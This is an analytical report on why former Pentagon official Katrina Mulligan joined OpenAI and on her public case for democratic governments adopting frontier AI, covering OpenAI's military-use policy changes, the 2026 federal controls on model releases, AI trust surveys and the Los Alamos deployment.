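# Katrina Mulligan's reasons for joining OpenAI to work on national security

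## Mulligan's government career and OpenAI's position on military work in 2024

Katrina Mulligan, a former senior official in the US Department of Defense, joined OpenAI in early 2024. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) at Oxford, where she spoke in October 2025, calls her OpenAI's first hire focused on national security. She works out with defense and intelligence agencies how they may use the company's models. Since mid-2025 she has argued in public that democratic governments need the most capable AI and that the companies building it should work with security agencies. Her stated reasons for joining OpenAI date from 2025 and 2026, after she had made the move.

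OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is a frontier AI lab, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon revealed separate deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to speed up its use of such models (DefenseScoop, *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say*, 2025). Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI's rules had appeared to forbid all military work.

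### From the White House to the Army

Before working in government, Mulligan was Barack Obama's paralegal and the first person hired for his US Senate campaign. She earned her law degree at UCLA in 2007. During her studies she spent a semester in Amman, Jordan, supporting Iraqi human rights programs for the American Bar Association, according to UCLA Law's alumni interview *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026).

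In 2013 and 2014 she was Director for Disclosures Response on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. She managed the government's response after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013 about surveillance by the United States and its allies. The documents revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and obtaining data from large US internet companies. Domestic surveillance was again a main point of contention when she defended OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

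She also worked at the Justice Department and in the intelligence community, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to a biography on the National Security Institute's page for *AI on the Battlefield*, a panel at George Mason University, she supported counterterrorism work after the Benghazi attack and the Boston Marathon bombings. Between government posts, she worked at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, where she rose to acting vice president for national security.

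Her last two government jobs were at the Pentagon. She was Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low Intensity Conflict, a senior post in the civilian office that oversees US Special Operations Command. She then became chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, the Secretary of the Army. Wormuth stayed in office until January 2025, but Mulligan left for OpenAI with most of a year left in the Biden administration, so a change of president did not end her appointment.

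### The usage policies before and after 10 January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, its published rules for customers using its models, banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) pointed out that this wording would seem to rule out any official use by the Department of Defense or another country's military. The rewritten policies told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and kept "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm, but no longer included the phrase "military and warfare".

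The new rule bans certain acts by anyone, rather than the whole field of activity the old rule covered, so an army can be a customer if it uses the models for something else. The Information suggested helping analysts interpret data and writing software code. The Intercept added processing procurement orders, and found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The old ban may never have had much effect, since OpenAI would not tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it intended to enforce it.

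OpenAI first presented the rewrite as a way to make its policies easier to read. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) describes the January update as an effort to be clearer and give more guidance on particular services, and does not mention the military. Niko Felix, a spokesman, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and gave "Don't harm others" as an example. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but repeated that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

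Felix gave a more substantial reason in a later email. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and he cited cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The new policy was meant to allow "the ability to have these discussions". Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* reported that the DARPA work was already under way. This explanation is much better than the earlier one about clarity, which could explain why the page was shortened but hardly why its plainest phrase was removed.

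Some later accounts overstate what OpenAI removed from its policy. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that OpenAI had erased its ban on using its models to develop weapons, although the January 2024 text still listed developing weapons as a forbidden harm. The same article quoted OpenAI telling the newspaper at the time that its policy did not allow customers to harm people, develop weapons or conduct communications surveillance.

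Critics consulted by The Intercept doubted that the remaining ban on weapons would be effective. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems who had written a 2022 paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, thought the company had shifted its emphasis from safety to legality, and much military activity is lawful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the wording too vague to show how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, so a company that helps run the system cannot honestly claim to have nothing to do with the weapon. Her objection also applies to the ordinary support work that the new rule was designed to allow, and a ban on weapons alone does not address it.

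Over the rest of 2024, OpenAI went from permitting military work to seeking it. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described a partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy quickly from private companies. It also described an August 2024 arrangement in which Microsoft and Palantir offered AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June. In December, OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. Lazzaro concluded that the company was now seeking out military uses it had forbidden a year before. Her article does not mention Mulligan, who seems to have kept a low public profile in her first year.

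### When she arrived and what she does

The best available date for Mulligan's hiring is February 2024, from Burke's *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (2026), an article for the investigative outlet The Lever. Burke gets another date wrong, placing the Anduril partnership in June 2025, six months too late. But Mulligan's own words support his date for her hiring. In a panel on 17 July 2025, transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), she said she had started "about a year and a half ago".

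ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, implies a different joining date. Its report on Mulligan's talk at a Cipher Brief conference says ChatGPT was "barely six months old" when she joined. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so she would have joined around June 2023. But the phrase is the reporter's, not Mulligan's, and it introduces a passage in which she compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before either possible joining date. The reporter most likely confused the timeline of the models with that of her employment.

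OpenAI relaxed its ban on military work about a month before Mulligan joined, so she did not bring about the change as an employee. Her job depended on it. Burke reads the new policy and the hire as the first steps in a plan to win defense contracts. The order of events fits that reading, but it fits equally well with a company that had decided to do some government work and wanted someone who understood the customer. Burke himself writes only that the change "could have been" a financial strategy.

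At Aspen, Mulligan said she thought she was the first person at OpenAI with any national security experience, "other than maybe Anna Makanju", a policy executive. She told UCLA Law that she spent her days designing guardrails for the technology's use, structuring agreements with the Pentagon and other security customers, and negotiating terms that balance innovation and risk. The role therefore involves both bringing in government partners and setting limits on what they may do, two tasks that can conflict.

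Mulligan's title at OpenAI has varied by year and source. Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*, a biography online by October 2024, says she "leads national security policy and partnerships". The Washington Times called her head of federal partnerships in June 2025, the month the company launched OpenAI for Government, its division for public agencies. Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* says she leads national security for that division. Since October 2025, sources have usually called her head of national security partnerships.

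The changes of wording probably reflect one real change. Sasha Baker, another former Pentagon official, joined in August 2024 and took charge of national security policy, according to Burke. She still had that title in April 2026, when Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) covered a speech she gave. In March 2026, UCLA Law still introduced Mulligan as the "first head of national security policy and partnerships", which describes her post when she arrived better than it describes the division of work by then.

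Mulligan probably still holds the job in late 2026. The latest dated evidence is from 12 August 2026, when the Revolving Door Project wrote in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) that she "now heads" the partnerships work. The project is a watchdog group that tracks people who move between government and the companies it regulates or buys from. On 2 November, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as a senior counselor on national security, a new role in which he replaces nobody. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, as lead for national security strategic initiatives. Neither appointment implies that Mulligan has left.

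### The record of her statements

The sources for her public remarks vary widely in quality. The Aspen transcript records her side of a whole conversation. The main written source for her talk at Oxford on 16 October 2025 is *Katrina Mulligan on AI, security, and the race to the future*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell that mixes paraphrase and quotation. The least direct source is Fortune (2026), which reported a social media post in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown relayed what she had told him about the Pentagon contract.

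| Date | Occasion | Form | Her reasons for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | AI+ Expo, Washington | Conference remarks, briefly quoted by The Washington Times | None reported |
| 17 July 2025 | Aspen Security Forum | Panel transcript | None; start date and early days only |
| 16 October 2025 | Blavatnik School, Oxford | Student newspaper report in Cherwell | One sentence, partly paraphrase |
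| Undated, probably late 2025 | Cipher Brief conference | Report by ClearanceJobs | None reported |
| Early 2026 | Pentagon agreement | LinkedIn post | Concerns the agreement |
| By 2 March 2026 | Pentagon agreement | Remark relayed by Brown, then Fortune | None; concerns the contract's scope |
| 3 March 2026 | UCLA Law | Alumni interview | Her fullest account |

Mulligan is not known to have explained her reasons for joining OpenAI in any post or interview from 2024, though she may have. The closest source, her Sunnylands biography, covers only her title and career. She gave her two known direct explanations about 20 and 25 months after she started. In the longer one, from the UCLA interview, she said the important decisions would be made at AI companies.

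These statements are good evidence of how Mulligan justifies her work and whether she gives different audiences the same justification, but much weaker evidence of what mattered most to her in the winter of 2023–24. When she made them, she represented OpenAI, often before people whose trust or business the company wanted, and people in that position tend to remember the reasons that still serve them. Neither explanation mentions pay, how OpenAI approached her, or what else she might have done, so it is unclear whether these influenced her decision.

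The UCLA interview appeared on 3 March 2026, the day after OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract under public criticism. The Information reported that Mulligan was helping to calm worried employees at the time. The interview doesn't mention the contract, which suggests that the conversation took place earlier.

Mulligan's own remarks at Aspen are the best reason to expect that her explanation for joining changed over time. She recalled that when she started, people in her field talked about risk "all the time" and were "a bit in a defensive crouch", but that by mid-2025 they had turned to what would happen if the country missed the opportunity. If her own emphasis shifted in the same way, an explanation recorded in February 2024 would have included much more about danger.

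## Her explanation: the important decisions would be made at AI companies

UCLA Law asked Mulligan how she had recognized the right moment to move from government to an AI company. Her answer takes only two paragraphs, but it is an argument with steps that a reader can check:

1. AI is as consequential as electricity, nuclear fission, the internet, the Human Genome Project or GPS.
2. Government was a "direct stakeholder" in all of those, whereas private firms alone are developing AI.
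3. Government struggles to build momentum unless there is an emergency.
4. So AI companies will make "the most important national security decisions of this decade".
5. She had something to contribute to those decisions.

Five months earlier, in Oxford, she had given a more personal reason. According to Cherwell, years in public service had taught her that "sometimes smart and well-intentioned people don't always make the right decisions", and this motivated her to join OpenAI. It is unclear from the report whether she meant colleagues in government, which would explain why she left, or AI developers, which would explain why a company of smart engineers might need someone who had worked through security crises. The second reading fits better with what she told UCLA Law. Either way, the remark applies equally to OpenAI's staff, including her, so it is a better argument for outside checks on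 the company than for relying on the people inside it.

### Whether government was absent

Her boldest claim is that no earlier technology of this importance developed without the government. GPS fits this claim best, because the Defense Department started the program in 1973, then paid for the satellites and ran them. The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's research agency funded from the 1960s. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy led the American side of the Human Genome Project, although a private firm, Celera, competed with them to finish first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in a Berlin laboratory in 1938, but the US government's wartime program produced the first reactor and the first bombs.

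Electricity is an exception. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882 with private investors' money, and the federal government became a large builder of power systems only in the 1930s. Later in the same interview, Mulligan lists electricity among the technologies that had skeptics before government "eventually realized they were essential to public service". Aircraft, which had obvious military importance, are another exception. The Wright brothers paid for their 1903 airplane themselves, while the War Department backed Samuel Langley, whose machine crashed into the Potomac. The Army bought a Wright airplane in 1909.

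AI research also received public money. The US Navy funded the perceptron, a 1950s ancestor of today's neural networks, and the Pentagon's research agency supported the leading university AI laboratories from the 1960s. Since October 2022, export controls on advanced chips have affected who can train the largest models. The CHIPS Act, passed the same year, set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing. According to the Revolving Door Project, two senior officials from the office that ran the program, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, later joined OpenAI. The subsidies came too late to help build the models Mulligan saw in early 2024, but they are hard to reconcile with "no direct government involvement".

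A narrower version of her claim, about who has the knowledge rather than who has the power, is much easier to defend. No agency commissioned, trained or owned the models that OpenAI and its rivals released from 2022 onward. Officials understood GPS because they had run the project, but they had to learn about frontier AI as customers. Mulligan made roughly this point at the Cipher Brief conference, where ClearanceJobs quoted her saying that the government "hasn't had a seat at the table from the start". She said this made it harder for policymakers to understand the moment and how fast they had to move.

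### Who decided in the summer of 2026

Mulligan has experienced slow government firsthand, but she has also worked in an emergency, running the White House response to the Snowden disclosures. Other speakers at the Cipher Brief conference shared her impatience. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said that only ten members of Congress had engineering backgrounds.

Events in 2026 support her view of emergencies but count against her view of who decides. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to determine which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to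 such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, intended for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. In late June the administration let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again,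 and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide.

The legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted all foreign nationals. The department also treated access to a model as an export, although a person who types a prompt never receives the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

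On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, where Mulligan once worked, argues that the administration's scheme is now voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), who wrote that article, pointed out in October in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

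That summer, officials decided who could use two of the most capable models in the world, and OpenAI changed a launch to suit them. It is now hard to maintain that companies, and not government, make the decade's main security decisions. Mulligan's answer therefore holds less well than it did, though she could not have known about these events when she gave it.

The government could stop a release, but companies still kept much of the initiative, and the government relied on them to identify risks. Transformer reported that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the Commerce order. Anthropic had restricted Mythos on its own before any official did. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

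Customers also have influence. The Pentagon wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request, according to records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI wrote that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should settle how governments use AI. This is compatible with Mulligan's explanation, because she was describing where decisions are made and the principles concern where they should be made. But under the same principles, OpenAI itself judges individual government uses and builds up a body of "case law" from its rulings. In that respect her description is accurate, because a private company is writing rules about state power.

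### What else the same premises support

Even if Mulligan is right that companies hold the knowledge and that government is slow, those facts could be a reason for a Pentagon official to stay rather than join a company.

If officials do not understand AI, the government's knowledge gap widens whenever one who could learn leaves instead. The Commerce order shows why this matters. The government had the power to make a model unavailable worldwide but no established test to justify doing so, and people who understood both security work and AI could have helped design one. They could have built on existing work. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024.

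OpenAI also sees a shortage of expertise in government. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), it pledged $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies that oversee agencies' use of AI, and promised that those bodies would control their own findings. Even so, an oversight body that learns about AI from a vendor is in a weaker position than one with its own experts.

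Mulligan would presumably answer with her remark about momentum, that the same effort achieves more at a company. Her choice depends on this premise more than on any other, and she supports it only from her own experience. It is plausible for one person, but if every capable official acted on it, government would become even slower.

Her premises also support the case for regulation. If unelected executives make decisions about national security, voters have good reason to bind them by law, and a law binds every lab, including those without someone like Mulligan. Electricity is a precedent, since private firms built the industry and public commissions then regulated it. Mulligan told UCLA Law that her courses taught her that rules "don't just constrain power, they legitimize it", which is close to an argument for such a law.

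Congress would have to pass a licensing requirement, because the administration could not lawfully impose one without statutory authority, a June 2026 analysis in Just Security argued. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the June order already provides a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which a mandatory system would need. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

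The James Madison Institute objects that any such choke point will become a political tool for the administration that inherits it. The government's feud with Anthropic makes that fear reasonable, but officials acted against the company through a confidential letter, without a new law. A statute with a right of appeal would have given Anthropic more protection than it had.

OpenAI supports some regulation. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the company also backs federal testing of advanced models. But according to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI has pressed for federal law to override state AI laws, and it spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

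### What an insider can change

The best argument for joining an AI company is that employees can change a product while it is still being developed, while regulators usually have to react to it afterward. Engineers decide how a model responds, and negotiators settle the terms of a contract, before most outsiders see either.

Sarah Yager's experience gives this some support. She became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026, after working on military matters for 30 years. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reports what she said about the job at a New York conference in October. OpenAI had approached her shortly after it signed its agreement with the Pentagon. She did not accept at once because she suspected that the company wanted her as what her interviewer called a "branding exercise". She talked to employees, found that younger ones were worried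 about what they were creating, and decided to see whether she could make a difference.

She said she brought in international experts to type prompts about high-stakes military situations, and that engineers adjusted the models based on the responses. "That had never been done before," she said of the experts' tests. She also worked with researchers on how the models handle the laws of war. If she is right, an insider changed the product within four months. But OpenAI had by then employed a national security lead for more than two years without running such tests, so having an experienced official on staff had not been enough. Mulligan had a different job, and the tests were run only after OpenAI hired someone specifically for human rights.

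Yager's account has the same weakness as Mulligan's, since both women were describing their own usefulness while OpenAI employed them. Yager was more openly uneasy. She said that what military forces might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night", and that she did not want an AI company telling her what is good. She claimed influence over how models answer, but not over how the Pentagon uses the answers. Forlini mentions a CNN report that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese ship because of a false AI-generated intelligence report. Deciding whether to trust such a report is also an important national security decision, and officers make it outside AI companies.

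### The revolving-door criticism

Critics of moves like Mulligan's say that OpenAI hires former officials to win contracts and influence, and that the officials go along with it. Burke documents the hiring well in an April 2026 article for The Lever, which identifies more than a dozen people from both parties with government experience, ten by name and the others only by their former jobs. He also found movement in the other direction. In 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief, and neither had to recuse himself from future contract talks between the Pentagon and OpenAI.

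Burke offers less evidence about Mulligan herself. He calls her a staffer to senior Pentagon officials, which understates her role as a principal deputy assistant secretary. The journalist Seth Harp told him that her special operations connections could help OpenAI win money from the military's classified "black budget", but Burke names no such contract. He credits the 2026 Pentagon agreement to Joseph Larson, a former Pentagon and Anduril official whom the department contacted as its talks with Anthropic faltered. Larson's case supports the general charge that connections bring in business, but it doesn't involve Mulligan.

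Burke hedged about a financial motive, but Jacobin dropped the hedge when it reprinted the article. Its headline was *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution? Military Contracts*, and a caption states as fact that the company is seeking military work to cover its losses.

The Revolving Door Project counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI in August 2026, including Mulligan. That was more than at any other AI company. It found 14 at Anthropic and over 100 across the industry. The project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) explains that its researchers found senior people through targeted searches and checked their careers against biographies and government records. This method can establish who moved where but not why, and without figures for other industries it can't show whether AI companies attract an unusual share of former officials. The 14 at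 Anthropic also complicate the inference about contracts, because Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

The project infers from the pattern that these officials "choose to help AI companies shore up their political power". It concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some career officials out of government, but says they could have found work elsewhere. The concession does not apply to Mulligan, who left voluntarily under Biden. The project worries mainly that people like her will return to run AI policy or procurement in a future Democratic administration, which her account of why she left does not address.

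Mulligan says she went where she expected the important decisions to be made, and she joined OpenAI when the business was still speculative, about 16 months before the company won its $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025. That month she also told a Washington audience that developing AI safely "means we have to partner with government", according to The Washington Times. On that view, arranging contracts is part of making the technology safe.

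This reply explains why Mulligan took the job but not why OpenAI hired her. A company can hire someone for her contacts even if she joins to improve its decisions. OpenAI also hired the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll, two months after he left office. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that OpenAI recruits significant officials to strengthen both its relationship with government and its business there. Driscoll said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. Nearly anyone taking such a job could say the same, so Mulligan's actions in the position would be a better test of her explanation. Neither her UCLA answers nor her critics' articles mention a contract she turned down or a limit that exists because of her.

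## Her case that democratic governments need frontier AI

Mulligan made her fullest known case for government use of AI at the Aspen Security Forum on 17 July 2025, where she spoke alongside Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, and Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman. She argued that the United States and its allies could build the world's best AI and still lose to China because they fail to use it. The transcript is rough, but the argument is clear enough, and she repeated it to UCLA Law in March 2026.

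### Winning the technology and losing on adoption

Chhabra introduced the argument by saying that the United States had to build the most advanced models, spread American rather than Chinese AI around the world, and adopt AI at home. He said a country that led in models and exports but adopted AI too slowly would face "some sort of strategic surprise".

Mulligan offered a reason this might happen. She cited an Edelman survey that found trust in AI was in the 30-percent range in the United States, Britain and other Western countries, and in the 70-percent range in China and the developing world. When she said the West might win the race to artificial general intelligence, the moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, added that people would be too scared to use it, and Mulligan agreed. By 2026 she was making the point more concisely, saying that democracies could win on the technology and "lose the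 race on adoption".

Her other argument, which she made to UCLA Law, is that public institutions must deliver better results to keep their legitimacy, that many are not getting more resources, and that AI is "the only resource I know of" that can make up the difference. The claim about AI is too strong, since agencies can also simplify their rules or replace old software. But this argument is easier to check than her argument about China, because an agency can measure whether its services improve.

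Chhabra agreed with nearly everything she said, including her praise for the Pentagon's new AI contracts. They differed mainly over war, where he wanted the labs and the Defense Department to work out how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might be used in fighting, while she advised against starting there. Their agreement suggests that the industry shares her case for adoption, but it is little evidence that the case is right, since both had served in the Biden administration and worked for companies with new Pentagon contracts.

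### What the trust figures measure

Her figures for the two main countries are correct. The survey was almost certainly *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025) by Edelman, a public relations firm. Edelman asked people in 28 countries to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale and counted the top four answers as trust. *The AI Trust Imperative*, Westcott's commentary for Edelman, gives 72% for China and 32% for the United States.

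She was wrong, though, to tell UCLA Law that "much of the rest of the world" was above 70%. Only six of the 28 countries reached that level, and the average was 49%. By the time she said this, Edelman had also published a newer poll of five countries, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), which included a question about AI use at work.

| Country, October 2025 | Trust AI | Employees using AI at work at least weekly |
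|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 60% |
| Brazil | 67% | 61% |
| Germany | 39% | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 37% |
| United States | 32% | 37% |

Trust in AI and use of it rise together, as Mulligan would expect. Distrust may slow adoption, but it doesn't prevent it. China leads the United States by 55 points on trust but only 23 on use, and Brazilians use AI at work as much as the Chinese do, though their trust is 20 points lower. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes Americans as souring on AI while finding more reasons to use it.

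Much of the gap reflects a broader difference in trust. On an index of trust in institutions generally, Edelman (2026) scored China at 80 and the United States at 47. Some people in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust a technology their government promotes.

A bigger problem is that Edelman surveyed the general public, whereas Mulligan wants to explain why agencies are slow. Public doubts can make politicians cautious, but they don't determine whether an intelligence analyst has access to a model. At Aspen she explained the slowness more directly, saying that the change of president had removed the officials the labs had spent time educating and that AI tools were not available at every Pentagon workstation. The trust figures also don't show how quickly China's army or ministries are adopting AI, so they cannot support her claim that the US government is moving "far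 slower than our adversaries".

Americans may also have good reasons for their low trust. Edelman asked those who rarely or never use AI why they don't use it more. Of these, 43% said they did not trust the technology, 44% worried that their data would not stay private, and 36% worried about what AI companies would do with it. Only 5% said the technology was too complicated. When Edelman asked what would make Americans more enthusiastic about AI, the most popular answer was evidence that it was helping the country, at 64%. Fewer media stories about AI nightmares came last, at 38%.

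Many Americans also doubt that anyone is supervising the companies properly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. It also found that 41% of Americans expect federal rules to be too weak, while 27% expect them to be too strict. Mulligan gave these doubts some support at Aspen, when an audience member asked who chooses the values in AI models and she answered that the companies do, without "any real regulation or oversight". She added that OpenAI publishes its choices in a document called the Model Spec so that people can debate them. This is useful, but the company still makes the choices.

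Other results in the same poll support her argument. Only 18% of AI users who reject its growing use said they had had a very bad experience with it, so most of them distrust it for other reasons. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas were at least 36 percentage points more likely to trust it than people who noticed no effect. This is consistent with her favorite line, that nobody gets fit by reading about working out. But the gap could also exist because people who already trusted AI used it more and gave it more credit.

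### What she asks of labs and agencies

Mulligan wants the labs to routinely let security officials look "under the hood" of new models before release. In July 2025 this happened only when people like her and Chhabra arranged it. She also wants labs to show officials what each jump in capability means for their work. OpenAI's demonstrations had covered the analysis of imagery and maps, the tedious parts of cybersecurity, and drone development. Drones were an odd choice because OpenAI's rules forbid customers to develop weapons, though not every drone is a weapon.

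Mulligan thinks agencies should first give the tools to their staff, because soldiers and intelligence officers will find the best uses. She told the Cipher Brief conference, as ClearanceJobs reported, that each agency should then pick the three to five processes that define its mission and rebuild them around AI. The most ambitious step is to commission models trained on government data for tasks with no commercial market.

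In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes. FedScoop's *Inside OpenAI’s growing business with the federal government* called Mulligan a key driver of the company's federal work. She liked that the Pentagon had asked the labs to help work out what it needed, because she thought the labs had "better insight into what it should be doing than they do". Normally, she said, the Pentagon settles its requirements in secret and then tells industry what to bring.

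A few minutes earlier she had said that the most transformational ideas would not come from industry. The two remarks can both be true, since labs know what models can do and officers know what the mission requires. But a supplier that helps define a need is also well placed to sell the solution, and she did not discuss how the Pentagon should guard against that.

In June 2025, Mulligan said that safe development requires a partnership with government. Her argument is most convincing where the government knows something the company doesn't. OpenAI had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to assess whether its models could help someone create a biological weapon, a subject where a weapons laboratory has rare expertise. A contract to automate paperwork may be worthwhile, but it does not make a model safer in the same way.

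She would start with the Military Health System, including the treatment of traumatic brain injury, and with back-office work such as helping the Pentagon pass an audit. She would also use AI in intelligence analysis to connect scattered information in more data than people can read. She said of warfighting, "I would advise that we not start there", because the models needed more testing first. The Pentagon had not committed to that order, and in its notice of the June contract it asked for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

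Three months later, when asked at Oxford what concerned her most, she named mass surveillance, removing humans from decisions, and weapon development, according to Cherwell. At Aspen she had said that OpenAI was not doing the first two "right now", but that she did not know what the future held and that the company would have to stress-test its policies as models improved. Intelligence analysis, which she chose as an early use, is also close to mass surveillance, because software that can connect scattered records about a terrorist suspect can do the same for anyone else.

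### OpenAI's position in October 2024

The company had published its own case nine months before Aspen. On 24 October 2024, the day the Biden White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development", guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. It listed its values for security work as democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against those values and the usage policies. Its examples were scientific research, logistics, translation and summaries, and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

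Mulligan's early uses would fit on that list, and since she worked on national security policy she may have helped to write it, although OpenAI named no authors. Her emphasis was different, though. OpenAI wrote about leading in development and setting norms, and called its approach "careful" and "measured". Unlike the company, Mulligan warned that a country can lead in development and still lose, used public trust to explain why, expressed impatience with slow agencies, and proposed models trained on government data. She said much less than the company had about how it decides which uses to refuse.

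### Model weights at Los Alamos

Her best example is OpenAI's work with the national laboratories that look after US nuclear weapons. On 30 January, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement for OpenAI and Microsoft to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised that it would conduct a "careful and selective review" of uses and that its researchers with security clearances would give advice.

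Most customers send their questions to computers that OpenAI or a partner runs. Scientists can't do that with nuclear secrets, so OpenAI placed the model weights on Venado, which the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Mulligan said at Aspen that the company had never before deployed its weights outside its own infrastructure. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model and named plutonium aging as one research subject.

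The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so each year its laboratories must judge from simulations, smaller experiments and old test data whether its warheads would still work. The warheads contain plutonium, which slowly damages itself through radioactive decay. Mulligan said the judgment gets harder every year. She hoped AI would speed up the science enough for the country to go longer without explosive tests.

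The hope is reasonable, but officials have claimed less. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, mentioned in its announcement using AI to analyze diagnostic data, design experiments and improve its facilities (NNSA, 2025). It did not link the model to the policy against testing.

A president can also order a test for political reasons, however good the science is. In October 2025 Donald Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that later statements by senior officials didn't clarify whether he meant explosions. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that full tests would backfire by giving other countries a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The following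 September, the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

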